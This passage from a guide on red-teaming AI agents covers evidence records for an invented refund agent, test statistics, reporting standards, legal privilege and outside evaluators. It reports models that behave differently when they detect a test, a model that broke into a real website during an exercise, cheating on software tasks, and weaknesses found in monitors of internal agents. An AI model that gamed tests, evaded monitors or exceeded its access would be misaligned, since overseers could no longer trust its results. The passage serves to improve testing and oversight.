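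## What should the evidence trail contain?

A director who sees "improper refunds: repaired" on a list of findings has to take somebody's word for it, unless the shop has kept the records behind the entry. The contents of those records should depend on who will use them.

Engineers need to reproduce the attack before they can repair the weakness. A manager deciding whether to release the system needs to know what could go wrong, how often, and how confident the testers are. An auditor may trace a few findings months later, following each from the test to the decision and the repair. A regulator may compare the company's test results with what the company told its customers. A court may have to establish who knew about a weakness, when they knew, and what they did next.

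The shop should keep one detailed record of each round of testing and make every summary refer back to it, because no single document suits every reader. An engineer can work from a raw transcript that would be almost useless to the manager, whose one-page summary contains nothing the engineer can run.

### A sample record

The table shows how the shop might record the retest of 11 February. By then, the payment software required a carrier's scan for refunds above $50, and a filter screened requests for smaller ones. The details are invented.

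| Field | Entry for the refund agent | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Agent 4.2, exact model version, and saved copies of the system prompt, filter and payment rules | A change to any of these can change the result |
| Scope and exclusions | Refunds on goods the customer has kept. Not tested: gift cards, stolen accounts, languages other than English | Readers might otherwise assume that the result covers them |
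| Test conditions | A copy of the shop with invented customers and realistic orders; the attacker has an ordinary account and 10 messages per attempt | Real attackers may have more access or more patience |
| Attempts | 20 withheld wordings, 15 tries each, at both price levels: 600 in total. Four timed out, and the testers reran them | A count of successes means little without the failures |
| Result | Above $50, 0 of 300. Up to $50, 6 of 300, with no wording working more than twice | An average can hide one wording that works well |
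| What stopped the attacks | Above $50, the agent approved 54 refunds and the payment software blocked them all | Identifies the control that everything depends on |
| Honest requests | The agent refused 30 of 1,000, up from 20 before the fixes | Shows what the repair costs customers |
| Scoring rule and judge | Success means that money leaves a test account. Code checked every attempt and detected all 20 refunds that testers had planted | A judge that misses successes makes the agent look safer |
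| Time and skill | Two testers, six hours each, no new attacks written | Indicates how much effort the repair has withstood |
| Raw material | All transcripts, in a restricted folder | Lets others check the scoring or repeat the test |
| Decisions | Owner closes the finding above $50; finance director accepts the rest until 13 May, or until the model or limit changes | Shows who decided what, and why |
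| Links | Original finding, the three fixes, regression tests | Lets an auditor follow the whole history |

The entry on what stopped the attacks is easy to leave out. No attack succeeded above $50, but the agent still treated the false story as true 54 times in 300 (18%), and only the payment software prevented the refunds. Someone who saw only that no attack had succeeded might conclude that the model was now reliable and remove the scan to save customers time.

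The time and skill recorded for the test limit what anyone can conclude from it. The testers reused attacks from January, so the result can't show how well the repair would withstand someone who had studied it for a week.

The shop should keep transcripts of failed attempts too. If it later gets a better judge, it can rescore the old transcripts and compare the old and new rounds by the same standard. New testers can also see which ideas the team has already tried. To show that nobody has altered the files, the shop can store a hash of each one where the testers can't reach it. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so an edited file will no longer match its stored hash.

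Testers should record the version, scope and scoring rule before the first attempt. If they wait until they have seen the results, they may be tempted to rule an awkward success out of scope.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose every attempt has the same unknown probability p of success. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

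upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For the 300 failed attempts on refunds above $50, the bound is about 1%, which is significant in a busy service. If an agent holds 100,000 conversations a month and 2% of them are attacks, a 1% success rate means about 20 successful attacks a month. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

Attackers can also keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

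Red teaming often breaks the assumptions behind the bound. The 300 attempts used only 20 wordings. If each wording either always works or never does, the testers have in effect made 20 attempts, and up to 14% of similar wordings could still work. Judge errors also weaken the result. If the judge misses half of the real successes, the upper bound doubles from 1% to 2%, even if all 300 attempts are independent.

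A more basic problem is that test attacks are not a random sample of real ones. A polling firm can generalise from 1,000 voters because it picks them at random. Testers try whatever occurs to them, while real attackers drop what fails, repeat what works and tell other people. If a customer finds a wording that works 40% of the time and posts it online, most later attackers may use it. The success rate will then climb towards 40%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Nasr and colleagues used adapted attacks to show how far a rate measured on fixed attacks can understate the danger.

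A clean result shows only that a particular team, with the time and methods in the record, found nothing. For refunds above $50, the shop can put more trust in the carrier's scan. If engineers have verified that check, it justifies more confidence than any number of red-team attempts the shop could run.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring the ability to detect tests, explains that a model may then behave well, or it may behave badly because it works out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The shop's measured success rate could therefore be too low or too high.

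There is good evidence that models distinguish tests from real use internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from real use, the best classifier for each model identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not show that the models act on the difference.

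The evidence on whether models act on their awareness of being tested is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, altered a model's reasoning about its situation. Covert behaviour increased when they suppressed that reasoning and decreased when they added reasoning about being in a test. This is fairly strong evidence that the awareness affects behaviour, because the researchers changed it directly.

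On the other hand, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. This could explain the conflict. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, similarly warns that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

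According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to issue a formal assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Much of this research concerns models that might misbehave on their own initiative, but it may also matter to the shop's tests of whether a customer can fool its agent, because an agent that recognizes a test could be harder to fool. Test data is often easy to recognize, with customers called Test User 1 and orders for exactly $100. The testers can run the same attacks on one copy of the shop with obviously fake data and on another with realistic data. If the attacks work 2% of the time on the first copy and 6% on the second, the shop should record both figures and rely on the second.

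Testers can also search the transcripts for places where the model says it is being tested and report those attempts separately, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. A shop that rents its model can't make this adjustment because it has no access to the model's internals.

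### What published standards require

Published standards mostly cover what a company tells outsiders, and it should keep more than that for itself. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions and the uncertainty in the scores. If an AI model did the grading, the report should state whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automatic ones. The developer should also explain which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

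STREAM covers benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red teaming. The shop would also have to record the attackers' time, skill and access, and the links to repairs. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a clear report of a badly designed test could get full marks.

The EU Code, formally the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), covers more of the decision. A developer's report must justify the risks and describe how the developer decided to proceed. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs, and the EU's AI Office can ask for more. Random selection is a good rule for the shop too, because it stops testers from showing managers only flattering transcripts. Every updated report also needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

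A flaw report, like those the FLARE-AI system passes on, has the narrower purpose of describing one weakness to the people who might repair it. The recipient needs the version, the steps and the effect, but not the sender's internal decisions. If the shop has kept the fields in the table, it could produce this report from its own record in a few minutes.

### How well do companies' reports meet them?

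Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met, fully or partly, by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. None of the reports included example questions, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would prove the developer's conclusions wrong. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

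One of their examples shows how much a test setting can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. In a harder version, which required picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but not what it might hide. The test's designers did not publish their recommendation to use the harder version until later.

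All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which appeared after the reports they graded. However, two analysts scored most of the tests independently, and the companies had a chance to object. The three reports were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

A larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), found similar gaps. Of about 50,000 published benchmark results, 96.5% lacked at least one detail from a minimal set needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to check it against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that published accounts of outside audits are also inconsistent and that, by some analyses, their quality has declined. Companies' private records may be much better, but outsiders have no way to tell.

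### How long to keep records, and who may see them

Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, *Article 18* of the EU AI Act will require providers to keep their documentation for 10 years after a system goes on the market, and *Article 19* will require them to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Developers that sign the EU Code must keep descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least 10 years after a model's release, and records of serious incidents for at least five years.

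Six months is a short time to keep logs for red teaming. If an auditor visits once a year, the shop may already have deleted the logs needed to tell whether a customer exploited a weakness. The shop should therefore copy the relevant logs into the evidence trail when it confirms a finding.

Waiting for an incident before collecting evidence is also risky. The EU Code warns that the relevant information may be lost, overwritten or scattered by the time a developer learns of an incident. It generally gives developers only five days to send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the chain of events that led to it.

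None of these rules is likely to cover the refund agent. The shop could reasonably keep the main records while the agent is in use and for as long afterwards as anyone could sue over it. It may have to delete real customers' conversations sooner for privacy reasons, which is another advantage of testing with invented ones.

Some records are dangerous to share. STREAM lets developers leave hazardous details out of a public report if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms what it saw. Similarly, the shop's main record can describe the refund attack in general terms and give a reference number, while the wording that works stays in a folder open only to testers, auditors and the engineers making the repair. The engineers need those details to fix the weakness. The shop should log who opens the folder.

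### What regulators have demanded

On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

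The request for marketing materials matters because the FTC can investigate practices that mislead consumers. A test report showing that an agent gave out strangers' addresses would be damaging if the company had advertised the agent as secure.

State governments have made demands too. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT's users. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) concerns OpenAI models that broke into other computer systems during testing in July 2026. The attorney general demands all documents on that testing, including drafts, and the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when and why.

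### Does fear of disclosure discourage honest records?

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, argue that companies have a reason to write less. Good red teaming leaves a long paper trail that an opponent in court could use to prove the company knew about a flaw. The Alabama demand adds a worry for employees, since anyone who puts a concern in writing may end up on a list for the attorney general.

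One possible protection is attorney–client privilege, which in US law shields confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. Eichen and colleagues think it would probably cover a red-team report if lawyers directed the testing to advise on compliance, although no court had ruled directly on the question when they wrote. They recommend separate teams for legal and business testing. After a data breach at Target, the retailer ran two parallel investigations, and a court treated the one led by lawyers as privileged.

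Privilege has serious drawbacks for an evidence trail. A company can lose it by showing the report to a regulator or to too many of its own staff, so Eichen and colleagues advise keeping the group of readers as small as possible. But when few people can read a finding, the problem is harder to fix and audit. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts. Opposing lawyers can ask employees what the system does, even if the employees learned it only from a privileged report.

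Courts may also reject the privilege claim. Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* describes a copyright case against OpenAI in which the court refused privilege for certain prompts and outputs. Red-team transcripts consist largely of prompts and outputs, though a court might treat a safety test directed by lawyers differently.

A company without honest records is not much safer in court. Its staff can still be questioned, it may have to explain missing documents, and it can't show that it acted responsibly. Eichen and colleagues expect opponents to be most interested when a company has run tests but can't demonstrate an appropriate response, so its records of decisions and repairs may be its best defence. To reduce the fear of liability, the EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that wouldn't bind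 an American court.

Neither side of this argument gives data on what companies leave unwritten. Fear probably makes some testers more guarded, but writing carefully is better than writing nothing. Testers should record what happened and leave legal conclusions to lawyers. An engineer can use "The agent disclosed 3 addresses in 50 attempts" but not "this is clearly illegal", which may also be wrong. The shop can get privileged legal advice separately and still share its ordinary test records with the people who need them.

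### A test for useful evidence

The owner can judge any record by asking whether a stranger could repeat the test and whether the result could have changed a decision.

The owner can easily check whether a test can be repeated from its record by giving an old record to an engineer who had no part in the test and asking for the same result by the end of the day. If the original test had 6 successes in 300 attempts, 4 or 9 is close enough, because results vary randomly. If the engineer has to ask which system prompt the testers used, the record is incomplete.

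For the second question, the manager should write down before the test which results would delay the release. STREAM similarly calls for conditions that would prove a developer's conclusions wrong, which none of the three reports from 2025 provided. If the manager can't name such a result, the test had no bearing on the release decision, however well the testers documented it.

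## How does an outside red team differ from an internal one?

A colleague from another department who wasn't involved in the original test could repeat it, but customers and regulators will usually put more trust in someone the company doesn't employ.

Suppose the shop tells customers that its refund agent keeps their addresses private. The shop's own testers probably know more about the agent than an outsider could learn in a month. They can read its instructions, look up its past failures and question the engineer who wrote the order lookup. But customers have only the shop's word that these testers did the work and reported it honestly. An outside firm can vouch for the result if it had enough access to judge the agent and is allowed to share its findings.

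A company that shows outsiders its unreleased models or internal logs will normally make them sign a confidentiality agreement, so the outside testers with the most access are often the least free to describe what they saw. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which it carried out in partnership with the developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. METR needed nobody's approval to publish those three, but it had no inside information about how the developers trained or monitored the models.

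### Five kinds of tester

The table compares the main choices. The entries are generalisations, and a contract can change most of them.

| Tester | Independence | Access | Expertise | Time | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Low | Fullest | Knows the product well but may share its builders' assumptions | All year | Only with the company's permission |
| Hired specialists | Moderate, since they may want repeat business | Whatever the contract allows | Deep in one field | Days or weeks | Usually needs the client's approval |
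| Bug-bounty participants | High, but the company decides what earns a reward | Usually the same as any customer's | Very varied | As long as they care to spend | Limited by the programme's rules |
| Government institutes | High, though they often rely on developers' cooperation | Can include unreleased models and safeguards | Strong on threats to national security | Weeks, often repeated | Can publish, but keep dangerous details private |
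| Embedded evaluators | Moderate to high | From one training run to nearly everything staff can see | Deep, mostly on whether developers can control their models | Weeks or months | Conclusions, after redactions |

A company like the shop usually hires specialists. The large AI developers use them too, and Microsoft set up an external red-team alliance in July 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. A firm that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the client, but a weaker one than if its pay depended on the results.

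A bug bounty pays people who report a weakness, so the company gets a wide range of attackers and pays only for successes. It learns much less from a month without claims, because the agent may be secure or the reward may be too small to interest skilled attackers. Some programmes also require participants to keep their findings secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons.

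The shop has little use for the last two rows. Government institutes concentrate on the most capable models, and a returns department doesn't need six embedded researchers. But AI developers and their evaluators argue about access, redaction and delay, and the same issues come up in an ordinary contract with a security firm.

### What have outsiders found?

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI said CAISI found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could exploit them by combining conventional hacking with manipulation of the AI, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day of CAISI reporting them. A tester who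 looked only at the software or only at the model could easily have missed the combination.

The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that the institutes also found ways past its safeguards, and that one of these led it to redesign the safeguards instead of just blocking the attack. Both institutes succeeded partly because they had information that an ordinary user would not have.

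Outsiders can find a good deal quickly if their target is narrow. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That autumn, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent system and also found new vulnerabilities.

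Other outside results matter mainly because outsiders published them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models on the same test refuse more than 90%. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same tools, so its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. OpenAI may already have known about both problems, but a company is unlikely to publicize such results, and outside testing let readers learn them from organizations with no product to sell.

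Different teams also think of different tests. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said no single research team could explore every useful idea for an evaluation. That is a strong argument for a second team, though it could come from another department.

The evidence shows that good internal teams still miss things that a few capable outsiders can find within weeks. It doesn't show that outsiders are better testers, because nobody has given an internal team and an outside team the same product, access and time and compared their findings. Companies also have more reason to announce a successful collaboration than an unsuccessful one.

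Outside testing brings its own risks. OpenAI describes a test run by the security firm Irregular in which a setup mistake gave AI models access to the public internet. The target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and one model broke into the real site and used credentials it found there, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise. Each evaluator that holds a company's secrets is also another organisation that attackers could target. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

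### Why some evaluators want to work inside the company

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before release. During that time, a model that worked against its developer could do harm, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every running copy of the model, and a tester who has only the model can't check these. Apollo adds that a finished model may recognise that it is being tested.

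Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The reasoning still holds, because testing a finished product can't prevent an accident that happens while engineers are building it.

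Most deployers have less reason to let outside testers watch their engineers for months. A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds, for example, doesn't train a model, and the agent can do little damage before it has access to customers or money. The shop's outside testers should see the agent's real settings and permissions, but they don't need that long-term access.

### How the right to publish has changed

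Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show that it had a great deal of control over what outside testers could disclose. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before using their work in research publications, and had to submit the work for review first. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the contract. Apart from trade secrets, most of it stopped being confidential after two years, and one excerpt exempted research results obtained from publicly released versions of models.

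OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo, had published reports under such arrangements. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. A tester who knows the client must approve the report may soften criticism, even if the client never rejects anything. And if the contract is confidential, readers may not know the report needed approval.

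By early 2026, companies in at least one exercise were approving the disclosure of particular facts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

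That September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give embedded evaluators "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The letter called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose how much access they had. It also said that developers should not own evaluators, do significant other business with them or make their pay depend on their findings.

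OpenAI published its own principles for assessors a few days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these included time to fix weaknesses before anyone publishes them. Such a delay is reasonable if it has a limit, because publishing a working attack on the day it is discovered mostly helps attackers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A company can therefore control much of the evidence even when it does not control an outside team's conclusions.

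### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire specialises in analysing what happens inside AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. They differ considerably:

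| Evaluator | Length | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six people | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of scores | A report on released models only |
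| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Goodfire | A continuing collaboration | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings as the work proceeds; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI has common procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and delays before publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of how a dispute would work. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee receives the unredacted report, so at least one group with authority over OpenAI can check whether the redactions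 hid something important.

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they cannot publish results about it. This is the most serious limit in Transluce's agreement. Going by Apollo's argument, outsiders should worry most about these internal models. OpenAI also approves the embedded staff and decides on any requests for more access, though Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions.

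Apollo's terms protect its freedom to publish conclusions more than its freedom to publish the evidence behind them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how that limits its conclusions.

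The rule about conversations could keep useful information out of the reports. An embedded evaluator might hear over lunch that a boss had hinted at letting the defenders win, as a boss did in Ren and colleagues' study. There would probably be no document to support this, and the company would have little reason to confirm it. But gossip can be wrong, and staff would soon stop confiding in an evaluator who published it unchecked. The right to report a refusal is a reasonable compromise if the evaluator can say roughly what the refusal concerned.

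### METR's redacted assessment

METR's first assessment from inside Anthropic shows how much an outsider can say when evidence is withheld. The assessment covered the speed of AI research and was not a red-team exercise on a product, but both kinds of work face this problem.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, partly before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

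METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

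METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In its October announcement, Anthropic had given general reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The commercial reason is believable here, because competitors would like to know exactly how much computing power went into each improvement, but readers can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

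The published version still contains the estimate, its uncertainty and the effect of different analyses. The result is more trustworthy than the company's own statement, but much weaker than a finding that others could reproduce, because readers can't repeat the assessment or check how METR weighed the hidden evidence. Disclosing the redactions is valuable because it shows readers how much they are taking on trust and keeps the report from looking better supported than it is.

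METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

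The numerical difference is tiny, and Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, but "not yet" sounds more reassuring than "roughly two". An internal reviewer might have raised the same objection in a meeting, and the public would never have heard about it.

### Are embedded evaluators a real check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat some relationships of this kind as conflicts of interest.

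The hardest objection to answer is that METR lacks authority. It can only publish, and only while Anthropic continues to let it in. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors can order changes. METR has previously denied being an auditor or claiming to provide meaningful oversight, so this criticism applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR's description of its own work.

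The other two objections are partly right. Two and a half people can study one question in eleven weeks, but they can't monitor a whole company. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should help with staffing, though perhaps not with access. On independence, METR refuses payment and published a figure less reassuring than Anthropic's own statement. That one report is some evidence that METR doesn't simply repeat what the company wants, though it doesn't rule out the influence of social ties.

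Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on conflicts of interest doesn't cover an evaluator's pending job offer from the company under review, and can't remove the fear that a harsh report will end future access. That fear affects any evaluator who needs the company's invitation. The company can reduce it by fixing the dates of several assessments in advance, so that it can't quietly drop the evaluator after a critical one.

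Critics of OpenAI's pilots had a different complaint, that the pilots fall well short of what Altman had promised. One critic, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

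Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak knew how such work goes, having been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, but was also in a dispute with a former employer. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, which supports the critics' basic point.

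Within three weeks, Apollo complained too. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

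If Meinke is right, the narrower scope would be particularly damaging to Apollo's work, because narrow access is much better suited to finding weaknesses than to showing that there are none. A red team needs only one successful attack to show that a weakness exists, which is why one person could find several in three weeks. Apollo has to assess claims such as "training did not incentivise subversion". It could disprove that claim with a single clear counterexample, but a clean result from one part of one model's training is little evidence about the rest.

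The dispute also shows the value of Apollo's right to discuss its conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. If the contract's terms had been secret, the public might have learned about the disagreement only from a vague sentence at the end of a report, or not at all.

### What to put in an ordinary contract

The shop can borrow several of these terms when it hires a security firm to test the refund agent. The firm should be free to state what it tested, what it asked to see and what the shop refused to show it. As with internal reports, managers should correct errors but leave the findings alone, except that the shop may remove secrets such as customers' details or the exact wording of an attack. If the firm wants to publish, the shop should get a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to make repairs. After that,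 the firm should no longer need the shop's consent. The complete report should go to a director who doesn't run the product.

Access is easier to arrange than in an AI laboratory because the shop has fewer secrets. If it hires the firm for ten days, the testers could spend the first three using only an ordinary customer account, which shows what a stranger can do. For the remaining seven, they could have the system prompt, the list of tools and an engineer to answer questions, so they can look for weaknesses that a stranger would take months to find. They should report the two stages separately, since an attack that needs inside knowledge is less urgent than one that any customer could find by accident.

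The shop should also keep its internal list of findings from the outside team until the last day. Outsiders who read it at the start tend to test the same things. On the last day, the two teams can compare lists and see which weaknesses the internal team left out, including any it had known about for so long that nobody thought to write them down.

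## What does an outside sign-off certify, and for how long?

When the security firm finishes its ten days of testing, the shop will probably want to tell customers that an outsider has "signed off" the refund agent. That phrase could stand for any of four statements:

| Statement | Who can make it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested it" | Anyone who ran a test | Whether they found anything |
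| "We found these problems" | The testers | Whether there are others, and whether anyone has repaired these |
| "It met this standard on this date" | An assessor with written criteria and enough access to check them | Whether the standard was strict enough, and what has changed since |
| "It may be released" | Someone with authority over the launch | Whether the decision was wise |

Only the last statement determines whether customers get the agent. Outside testers can rarely make or block it, though governments sometimes can. The US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and the European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. An outside assessor has a say only if a law, a contract or the company's own rules make its approval a condition of release. For example, some products under the EU's high-risk rules will need an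 outside body's certificate before they go on sale. By contrast, a US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

Most AI red-team reports contain only the first two statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders mainly assess AI systems and seldom verify individual claims a company makes, partly because those claims are too vague. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, which is useful to know, but there is no agreed pass mark to judge that figure against.

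Red teaming also suits the second statement best, because an attack that nobody tried might still succeed. An assessor who wants to state that the agent met a standard therefore needs one that a test can show was met, such as "none of these 300 attempts moved more than $50", rather than "the agent is secure".

### A one-year certificate for AI agents

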